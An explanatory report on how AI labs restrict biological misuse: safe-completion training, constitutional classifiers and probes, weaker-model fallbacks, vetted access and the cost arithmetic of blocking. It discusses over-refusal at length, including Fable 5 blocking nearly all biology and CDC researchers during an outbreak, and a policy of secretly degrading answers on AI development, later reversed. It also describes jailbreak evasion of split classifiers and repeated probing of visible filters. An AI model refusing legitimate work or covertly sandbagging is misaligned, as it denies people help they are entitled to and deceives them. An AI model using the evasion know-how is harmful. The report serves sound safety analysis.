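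The article proposes intermediate warning levels that would favor caution. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are already similar. A warning level below CB-2 would have suited Mythos 5 well. Anthropic chose to add protections when the model came close to CB-2, and a rule requiring them would let outsiders check that it does the same next time.

### What the US government has done since June 2026

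Since June 2026, a lab's own approval has not always been enough to keep a model on the market. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government and planned to consult it on widening access. Three days after the launch, on 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card, attributes the suspension to a US export-control directive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page says access to Fable 5 was later restored.

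Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the directive came from the Commerce Department and that the models returned on 1 July. It also describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework, which would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

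That description seems fair for the most capable models. A company may be free to refuse to give early access, but it has a strong reason to cooperate because it has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two products within days of launch.

Government review could provide the outside check that the labs' own procedures lack, because officials can examine a model before release and have no product to sell. But in November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was withholding details of the framework. Until it publishes its criteria, the public can't tell how well the review works, including how much weight officials give to biological risk and whether they agree with a lab that a model has stayed below a threshold.

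## What the added restrictions do

Someone might tell a chatbot that their attempt to purify a toxin failed and ask what went wrong. They could be developing an antivenom or planning a poisoning. If the model has the heavier protections, its training affects its answer, a safety classifier checks the exchange, and the company can later review the account. The company also pays people who report weaknesses and guards the model's weights against theft.

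### Training the model to give safer answers

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer in full and those it should decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) explain that this works badly for dual-use subjects because the model has to guess what the user intends, often from the wording alone. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks material. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information.

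OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, called safe-completions, which scores the model's answer rather than classifying the user's question. A model trained this way could answer the toxin question by explaining in general terms what purification involves, without giving the details that would fix the failed attempt.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers that another model wrote after consulting OpenAI's safety policy. In these examples, harmless requests get a full answer, and restricted ones get high-level guidance without operational detail. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, the example is a refusal with a brief reason and a suggested alternative.

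In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and two other models rate each one from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The training then rewards the model according to a simple formula:

reward = helpfulness × safety

OpenAI multiplies the ratings for helpfulness and safety, so a very helpful answer gets no reward if it is seriously unsafe. In an invented example, a detailed and dangerous answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with a useful alternative might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If OpenAI added the ratings instead, the dangerous answer would get 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so their rewards would be almost the same.

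OpenAI also changed its definition of an unsafe answer about wrongdoing. The definition used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions, but now depends on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. Intent still matters when it is obvious, so if a user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

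#### How the two kinds of training compare

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods in two ways. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Every model answered each of about 9,000 prompts four times. The prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations on sensitive subjects, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

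In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made the model safer on dual-use requests. Its safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious requests, though it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

The researchers also tested 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe, but the one trained with safe-completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on both measures, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

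The controlled comparison is better evidence about safe-completions, because GPT-5 Thinking differed from o3 in many other ways. The controlled results for biology suggest that safe-completions let a model help more without becoming less safe, but not that they make it safer. Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring. A bare refusal gets the lowest possible score, so a model that adds safety advice to its refusals will score higher even if the user finds the advice useless.

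Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grades. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version's answer more helpful 30% of the time. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful independent check. But OpenAI chose them for their record on general office work, and probably few of them could have told whether a laboratory detail was dangerous.

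### Building a filter from written rules

Training often fails against deliberate attacks. In Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's first classifiers of this kind reduced that to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

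Anthropic starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty category that includes ricin. The company then uses these rules to generate artificial harmless and harmful requests and answers, and trains the classifier to tell them apart.

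The harmless examples are as important as the harmful ones, because if toxins appeared only in the dangerous requests, the classifier could learn to block every mention of a toxin. With artificial examples, the company also doesn't have to collect large numbers of real requests for weapons, and it can produce new examples whenever it changes the rules. Anthropic used this process to make Fable 5's classifier less restrictive in August 2026.

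The first system had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude's website. That is about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking the two sides of an exchange separately. Some attacks disguised harmful content so that it didn't look dangerous to a classifier that saw only part of the exchange. Some of these attacks also lowered the model's score on a test of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who got past the filter might receive bad advice. But the drop varied between attacks, and Anthropic thought attackers could probably find methods that preserved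 more of the model's ability.

#### Two checks instead of one

Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the cost, the company added a cheap first check for every exchange and kept the expensive one for exchanges that the first check flags. In simplified form:

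average added cost = cost of the first check + share of exchanges flagged × cost of the second check

As a made-up example, suppose the first check adds 0.5% to the cost of an answer, the second adds 30%, and the first flags 2% of exchanges for the second. The average added cost would be 1.1%, compared with 30% if the company ran the second check on everything.

Two checks can also reduce wrongful blocking, because a harmless exchange is blocked only if both flag it. If the first check flagged 2% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirmed one in 40 of those, together they would block only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But a harmful exchange that the first check misses never reaches the second. The company therefore has to make the first check oversensitive and rely on the second to clear the harmless exchanges that the first one flags.

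In the final design, the first check is a probe, a small program that uses numbers the main model already computes internally while processing a conversation, so it adds very little computation. Anthropic also considers the probe harder to evade, since someone who can manipulate the model's wording may not be able to control its internal computations. Flagged exchanges go to a second check, which combines a probe with the larger classifier. Anthropic found that each caught things the other missed.

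| Measure | First classifiers | Newer classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use blocked | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations | 0.05% of harmless requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over one month |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1%, for Claude Opus 4 |
| Result of attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts by red-teamers |
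| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a bounty programme | None |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different requests. Anthropic worries about these most because making a weapon involves many steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each question has much more work to do.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer system, compares it with three earlier designs, including Anthropic's own reconstruction of the first. It ranks the final system as the most robust and the one that needs the least computation, and calls its refusal rate acceptable.

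The improvement is substantial, but the figures in the table are not directly comparable. Anthropic calculates that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, but it measured the two rates on different traffic. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is not an attacker's chance of success, because many attempts are variations on the same idea and anyone who finds a method that works can use it again.

The figures also apply only to classifiers with a narrow target. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop extended help with a weapons project. It did not aim to block isolated, easily found facts, such as a nerve agent's chemical formula, or to stop every jailbreak that works on only a few questions. Fable 5's launch classifier was much broader, so it would have blocked far more than 0.05% of a biologist's harmless questions.

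The automated monitors that OpenAI runs alongside GPT-5.5 Instant serve a similar purpose.

### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. HLTH (2026) reported that this model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch in June. By August, it was Opus 5.

This fallback reduces the harm of a wrongful block. If the classifier blocks a student's question about how vaccines work, the older model can probably answer it almost as well, whereas a refusal would leave the student with nothing. The company can therefore use a broader classifier than it could if every block ended in a refusal.

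Someone who makes a dangerous request gains little from the fallback, because the older model is less capable and has its own protections. Opus 4.8, for example, refused nearly all the dangerous requests in the BioTIER test.

Professional scientists lose more because they often need the abilities that Anthropic is holding back. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. In August 2026, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models for now. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted after that month's update.

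The added restrictions reduce performance much less across science as a whole. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards, scored 74.6%. The company attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The average gap can be small even if a toxicologist sees a large drop in performance, because most of the other tasks may never trigger the classifier.

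The fallback also works only while the company has a model that is useful but too weak to be dangerous. Such a model is becoming harder to find. Opus 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on the updated Virology Capabilities Test. Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable, so it could not serve as an unrestricted fallback for biology.

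### Looser restrictions for vetted users

A toxicologist whose questions keep going to a weaker model can apply for trusted access. The company checks who the user is and what they do, then relaxes some of the restrictions.

In June 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. By August, it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the programme would cover Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities and that enrolment for scientists would open soon.

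Anthropic says life science professionals can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company vets the organisations that receive Mythos 5.2, which can answer professional questions that Fable would pass to a weaker model.

Vetted users are still monitored, and Anthropic stores conversations for 30 days by default, which does not suit a drug company that wants to keep its unpublished research private. Anthropic has therefore developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated checks on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

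OpenAI's programme, Rosalind Biodefense, has a narrower purpose. It gives trusted institutions access to GPT-Rosalind, a biological research model that OpenAI introduced in April 2026, and to later models of the same kind. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the intended types of institution, including public health agencies, national laboratories, defence science organisations, academic groups, companies and biosecurity non-profits. Institutions need relevant expertise and internal rules for using the model responsibly.

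Approved institutions can use the models to develop treatments and diagnostic tests, assess threats, detect outbreaks and plan responses. OpenAI prefers projects with a clear defensive or public benefit, a limited scope and experts who can check the results. It has a separate route for government partners, with authorised users and strong data protection.

The approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, as a US executive order defines it. This generally means work that could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. A trusted laboratory gets more help than the public but still can't use the model for all the research it could legally do.

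The two programmes suit different people. A biologist at a drug company fits Anthropic's description easily but would need a defensive or public health project to fit OpenAI's. An independent researcher may struggle to qualify for either, because both companies rely heavily on institutions to vouch for their users.

Identity checks can distinguish between two people who send exactly the same question, which classifiers can't do from the wording alone. Even after approval, an employee of a trusted laboratory might misuse the model, or an outsider might steal a login. OpenAI therefore monitors use and can narrow or revoke an institution's access.

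### Account reviews and bounties

A classifier must check an exchange quickly, before the user sees the answer. A company can review conversations more slowly afterwards and look for patterns across many of them. One question about a failed purification may be innocent, but a series of questions about producing, concentrating and spreading the same toxin is much more worrying.

Anthropic runs additional classifiers on exchanges that have already taken place and trades information about threats with outside partners. OpenAI acts against the user as well as blocking the message, which it calls actor-level enforcement. Suspending an account stops someone from trying one wording after another, although they may be able to open another account. Monitoring can't undo help the user has already received, so it works best against long projects, where the company has time to notice.

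Companies also run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do. Participants in Anthropic's programme for its first constitutional classifiers found one universal jailbreak. When the company learns of a jailbreak, it can generate many artificial variations, add them to the training data and train a new classifier.

One bounty report can help block a whole family of attacks. The absence of reports is weaker evidence, because the people most dangerous to the company are the least likely to claim a reward. Bounties are still worthwhile, since the company would otherwise depend on its own staff and contractors to think of every attack.

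### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, without the company's classifiers or account reviews, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Leaving the weights unprotected therefore gives people a way around most of the company's restrictions.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and certain machines could run only software on an approved list. The controls mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers.

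One of Anthropic's less common measures takes advantage of the size of the weights. It limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold them:

time needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate of transfer

As a hypothetical example, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could move one terabyte in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, giving the security team far longer to notice and stop it. In 2025, Anthropic described its bandwidth limits as preliminary. It expected to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into its systems.

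OpenAI also restricts outgoing data and access to the weights. It monitors its systems continuously and has a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

### What open-weight models cannot keep

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. This lets researchers study a model closely, and lets companies adapt it and keep their data private. It also lets any user do what a thief could do with a stolen model, including try to remove its restrictions.

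After a developer publicly releases a model's weights, it can still run classifiers or fall back to a weaker model on its own website, but it can't force people to do either on their own copies. It can't see what people do with those copies, and it has no accounts to review or ban. Trusted access makes little sense when anyone can download the model, and the weights no longer need guarding. The developer can still pay for reports of weaknesses, but it can fix them only in future versions because it can't recall downloaded copies.

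Refusal training and safe-completions remain in the published model because training changes the weights. However, a user with enough skill and computing power can undo them with further training. These methods may still stop casual misuse, but a developer can't rely on them against a determined attacker.

Developers therefore try to limit what the model knows by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or removing the knowledge after training. Filtering is more thorough in principle, since the model never learns the material. But it can also remove useful science, and a user may be able to supply the missing information later. Removal after training can also go too far, for example by leaving a model unable to explain what ricin is.

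Developers can also test how dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered hazardous biological material from their training data. It then trained a version of the larger model to do as well as possible on dangerous biological tasks, as an attacker might. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the company's High threshold, and it published the weights.

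This test is sensible, but a company using it has to anticipate what attackers will be able to do for as long as copies of the model exist. The company can add a classifier to a model on its own servers if someone later finds a better way to draw out dangerous abilities, but it has to account for that possibility before releasing an open-weight model.

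## How strict to make the restrictions

A company that runs a safety classifier has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. If the classifier blocks requests that look only slightly suspicious, it stops more attackers but also more students, doctors and scientists. Blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, or a false positive, and answering a harmful one is called under-refusal, or a false negative. With a given classifier, a company can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A better classifier can reduce both, but it takes time to build, and the company still has to choose how strictly to set it.

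An Anthropic safety leader said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews. OpenAI executives, by contrast, reportedly told staff that models shouldn't say no too often, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

### When blocking is worth the cost

Suppose a company can estimate p, the chance that a request is harmful. H is the harm that would follow from answering a harmful request, and B is the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one. If the company answers, the expected harm is p × H. If it blocks, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when:

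p × H > (1 − p) × B

Solving for p gives the cut-off above which the company should block:

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is 10,000 times B, the cut-off is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. The company should then block a request that it is 99.98% sure is harmless.

| Harm of a harmful answer compared with the benefit of a harmless one | Block when the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 10 times | About 9% |
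| 100 times | About 1% |
| 10,000 times | About 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 times | About 0.0001% |

A policy with a very low cut-off will look absurd to nearly everyone it affects, because nearly all of them are innocent. It may still be right, but the argument for it depends heavily on the size of H.

H is much smaller than the harm of an attack, because one answer rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would do a billion times as much harm as the loss of one harmless answer, and that a particular answer raises the chance of the attack by 1 in 100,000. H is then 10,000 times B. A textbook fact raises the chance by almost nothing, so H is tiny even if the subject is a terrible weapon. A lab can be justified in blocking a question on a strong model but not on a weak one, because the strong model's answer would help an attacker more.

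Uncertainty about uplift therefore makes the cut-off equally uncertain. If a company overestimates tenfold how much its model helps an attacker, it will set the cut-off about ten times too low and block many people unnecessarily. If it underestimates by as much, it will let through requests it should have blocked.

B varies too. A student who can't get an answer about viruses can open a textbook, whereas a scientist working on a vaccine may lose days. If answering the scientist is worth 1,000 times as much as answering the student, and H is the same for both, the cut-off is about 0.01% for the student and about 9% for the scientist. A single cut-off will therefore be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

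The company will probably find p the hardest of the three to estimate, because dangerous users try to look like ordinary ones. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a scientist who asked Claude in May 2026 for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic banned accounts linked to this and similar research, saying the scientists had disguised its purpose. It did not name them or their institutions, partly because it was uncertain about their aims. A classifier that has to decide in moments can't be expected to judge intent much better than investigators who can study a whole account.

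Information about the user can improve the estimate. Anthropic says it considers "a range of account trust signals" for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, as one way to block fewer legitimate requests. This makes sense under the cost rule, since two people can send the same request with very different chances of intending harm. Using these signals could also disadvantage new users and people outside well-known institutions, who have had less opportunity to earn trust.

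The rule assumes that a block prevents all of the harm, but an attacker might rephrase the question or find the answer elsewhere, which makes H smaller than it seems. The rule also considers each request separately, although a dangerous project may consist of many requests that each look harmless, and this can make H larger than it seems.

### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests about biology, of which 100 are harmful (all figures here are invented). Its filter catches 95 of the harmful requests but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. If the company improves the filter to make 85% fewer false positives, it blocks about 7,500 harmless requests.

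| | Original filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95, if this stays the same |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 7,500 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.19% | 1.25% |

With either filter, about 99% or more of the blocked requests are harmless. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct blocks, so the high percentage doesn't mean the filter works badly.

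The original filter is still worth running if H is 10,000 times B. It prevents harm equal to the benefit of 950,000 harmless answers and blocks about 50,000 harmless answers. Without a filter, the company would have two options that are almost equally bad. It could answer everything, which would do harm equal to the benefit of 1,000,000 harmless answers, or block everything, which would lose 999,900 harmless answers. The filter is useful because it picks out a small group of requests that are about 19 times as likely as average to be harmful.

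The improvement spares another 42,500 harmless answers from being blocked, but the company gets the full benefit only if the filter still catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. Each additional miss counts as much as blocking 10,000 harmless answers. If the new filter missed four more harmful requests than the old one, the company would still come out slightly ahead. If it missed five more, lowering the catch rate from 95% to 90%, the change would do more harm than good.

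The same calculation shows why a company can't defend a broad filter by its overall benefit alone. Blocking the least suspicious requests must also be worthwhile on its own. In this example, blocking the 42,500 requests that the improved filter releases was worthwhile only if more than four of them were harmful.

### What a fallback changes

These calculations apply when a blocked user gets no answer. Fable 5 usually passes a blocked biology request to a weaker model, which lowers both H and B. They become the additional harm and benefit that the strong model could provide compared with the weak one.

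Suppose the weaker model gives harmless users 90% of the benefit and gives attackers 20% of the help. B falls to a tenth of its old value and H to four fifths. If H was 10,000 times B before, it is now 80,000 times B, so the cut-off drops from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000. A company with a good fallback can therefore justify a much broader filter.

The advantage disappears if the weaker model becomes nearly as dangerous as the stronger one. If the weaker model gave attackers 90% as much help, H and B would both fall to a tenth, and the cut-off would return to about 1 in 10,000. The fallback would also prevent very little harm.

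Some users don't get this benefit. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the switch happens automatically in the Claude apps, but developers who connect their own software to the model have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops. A block can also affect more than one answer when the model is partway through a long task. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on a set of business workflows, it scored the model zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

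### How Anthropic set Fable 5's limits

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It told users whenever a request about biology or chemistry went to a weaker model.

The company reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure could be this low even though the filter blocked nearly all of biology, because it covers everyone who used Fable 5, including the many people who used it for programming or office work. If, for example, 2% of sessions involved biology and the filter interrupted every one of them, biology would add only two percentage points to the total. The figure also includes blocks for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It shows that most customers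 rarely met a safeguard, but it is almost no help in judging how the filter affected biologists.

People working in biology noticed the restrictions immediately. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked them in a post that pharmaphorum quotes: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke, with one observer saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

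Anthropic had expected complaints and accepted them so that it could launch earlier. That is reasonable for a temporary restriction, because a biologist with the weaker model is no worse off than before the launch. The case for it weakens over time, because other people benefit from the new model while biologists fall behind through no fault of their own.

#### The August update

In early August, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a more precise one. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier after experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.

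In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company said people would see far fewer of them when asking about lab results or symptoms, or when studying biology, and that health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

The size of the reduction is evidence of how broad the original filter was. Unless the mix of requests changed, the new classifier lets through at least 85% of the biology requests that the old one diverted. Most of them were presumably everyday questions that Anthropic never considered dangerous.

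If the launch filter diverted almost every biology request, the update's 85% reduction would still leave roughly one in seven going to the weaker model. Anthropic hasn't given that figure, and the real share depends on what people ask. Readers would need the actual rate to judge how strict the filter still is.

Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups. Its classifier is meant to block the first two, which are clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones. It also blocks the third, requests that are "very likely benign", as a safety margin in case some are dangerous. It should allow the fourth, clearly harmless requests. At launch, the margin was wide enough to include requests that were almost certainly harmless. A later update narrowed it, but Anthropic said some false positives would inevitably remain.

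Fable 5 still diverts dual-use work by design, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A toxicologist whose legitimate question is blocked may call that a false positive, but Anthropic's definition counts it as a correct classification, so a lower published false-positive rate doesn't necessarily mean the toxicologist gets more help.

Questions about ricin, for example, are hard to classify. A question about how the toxin affects a cell could come from a biology lesson, which Anthropic wants to allow, but it is also toxicology, which the company says it diverts. The classifier has to treat it as one or the other, so some students will probably still be sent to the weaker model.

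#### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the August biology safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but it described their improvement differently. In August it had said that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. In September it said the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure counts every biology fallback, including justified ones, so a researcher could learn about the total number of blocks only from that figure. Both claims could be true, but the September one would be a smaller achievement because it covers only mistakes on easy questions.

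Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity rules further in the same release. It reported about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its programming tool, partly because it had started to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. It had also become more accurate at recognising harmless cybersecurity requests. In biology it reduced blocking only through more accurate recognition, and it directed professionals to its access programme instead of allowing requests it used to forbid.

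Version 5.2 does not appear to have changed this. On its help page, Anthropic tells users of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to expect fallbacks on a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including drug design, and it doesn't recommend any of the three for professional research.

### Did the update let more harmful requests through?

Anthropic says in its August announcement that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for missed harmful requests before or after the change.

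"Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%, and in the worked example, a fall of five percentage points in the catch rate was enough to turn a great improvement into a net loss. Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the system, so its filter may well have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In that case, it could block fewer harmless requests without missing any more harmful ones. But a company can also cut false positives by making the same filter less sensitive, and outsiders can't tell from a headline figure of 85% which of the two happened.

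Publishing a low catch rate might encourage attackers. Any catch rate would also be hard to interpret, because it depends on which harmful requests the company chose for the test. A filter that catches every crude request can still miss a careful one. But Anthropic has published comparable figures for earlier classifiers, including the success rate of automated attacks, so secrecy can't be the whole reason for not publishing a catch rate.

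A meaningful figure would also need a large test. If a company tried 100 harmful requests and its filter caught 95, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. That range is too wide for the company to detect the kind of decline that matters in the worked example. It would need thousands of varied harmful requests, and experts to confirm that they are harmful. Harmless requests are much easier to collect, which may be one reason companies report false positives more precisely than misses.

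### Disease researchers who could not get answers

Refusing legitimate requests does the most damage when the person asking needs the answer urgently. During an outbreak of hantavirus, which can cause severe and sometimes fatal illness, Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers working with information about pathogens, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

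The article, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, covers the case in one sentence. It does not report what the researchers asked, how long the restrictions delayed them or whether the delay affected the outbreak response. So the case shows that the restrictions affected people they were not meant for, but not that anyone became ill as a result.

Fable 5 was probably not responsible, judging by the dates. Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) describes a deadly outbreak on the cruise ship Hondius in May 2026, about a month before Fable 5 came out. If this was the same outbreak, the researchers were probably using an older model with Anthropic's narrower filters. Members of the public had similar trouble that month. In the online discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user wrote that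 Claude would answer questions about the virus itself, but the chat was flagged again as soon as they asked about developing a vaccine.

It is also unclear how the CDC researchers had access to Claude. NOTUS reported that earlier in 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, disabled its employees' access after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department may have restored access, or the researchers may have had it another way. Until someone publishes more detail, the case deserves less weight than the figures on everyday blocking.

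If the report is accurate, the case fits the cost rule well. A scientist at a public health agency is very unlikely to be planning an attack, and an answer during an outbreak may be worth thousands of times as much as an answer to a casual question. With p that low and B that high, the company should almost certainly answer. But a filter that checks only the wording of a request can't account for this. Approving such institutions before an emergency would be better than making the filter less strict for everyone, because nobody has time to apply during one.

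### How labs and researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers have two main ways to measure how often a system blocks harmless requests. One is to write a set of harmless requests and count the refusals, as BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal do. Because every system gets the same prompts, researchers can compare companies' systems and check whether those that answer more harmless prompts also answer more dangerous ones.

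A filter's measured refusal rate depends on how close the test prompts come to dangerous subjects. Almost any filter would block far more harmless questions about venom than about vitamins. A 20% refusal rate on difficult prompts therefore doesn't mean that ordinary users will have one request in five blocked.

The other way is to sample real traffic, as Anthropic did when it tested its newer classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comes closer to what users experience. But only the company can do it, and someone has to decide which blocked requests were harmless, usually without knowing who sent them.

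Companies also report their results with different denominators, and the same filter can look strict or lenient depending on which one they choose. The invented filter from the worked example illustrates this:

| Measure | Result for the original filter |
|---|---|
| Harmless biology requests that it blocks | 5% |
| Blocked requests that are harmless | 99.8% |
| All requests that it blocks, if biology makes up 2% of traffic | 0.1% |

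A company that wants to reassure its customers would choose 0.1%, and a biologist who objects to the filter would choose 99.8%. The first row is the most useful for judging the filter, because it doesn't change with the number of attackers or how many people ask about biology. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 at launch, the share of sessions with a fallback, was closest to the last row.

Fallbacks also complicate the older tests. If a researcher counts only refusals, a request that the weaker model answers will look like a success, even though the user didn't get the model they chose. A test of Fable 5 should record which model replied, and preferably compare the quality of the two answers. Otherwise a company could lower its measured over-refusal by adding a fallback, without letting any more requests reach its best model.

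Testing with a list of typed questions misses some blocks. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its saved memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger a block with content they never typed. For example, someone who asks for help formatting a thesis on snake venom might be blocked. When a block switches the conversation to a weaker model, it stays there until the user changes it back, and the original request may then set off the classifier again. One mistake can therefore affect many later answers, but a test that counts requests would record it only once.

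Complaints help labs find particular mistakes, and Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can correct its classifiers. Complaints are less useful for estimating how often the classifiers wrongly block requests, because many people will rephrase the question or use another company's model without telling anyone.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

People can complain about a block only if they know it happened. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users about blocks in biology and cybersecurity. But when the system recognised a request related to building advanced AI models, it would make the model less effective without telling the user. The system card disclosed this policy, which caused a "huge outcry", according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

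Anthropic reversed the policy within days of the launch (Fortune, 2026), and Willison quotes its apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company would now send flagged requests about AI development openly to Opus 4.8, as it already did with those about biology. It also corrected the system card to say that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from the others.

The company's reason for hiding the safeguards is also relevant to biology. It said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly, with "very few false positives". It also warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false positives until it had improved its classifiers, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

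When a block is visible, an attacker knows the attempt failed. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of getting past a filter. Someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can see which attempt worked. With a hidden safeguard, the same person would get 100 answers and might not be able to tell a good answer from the rest, especially if they are a novice.

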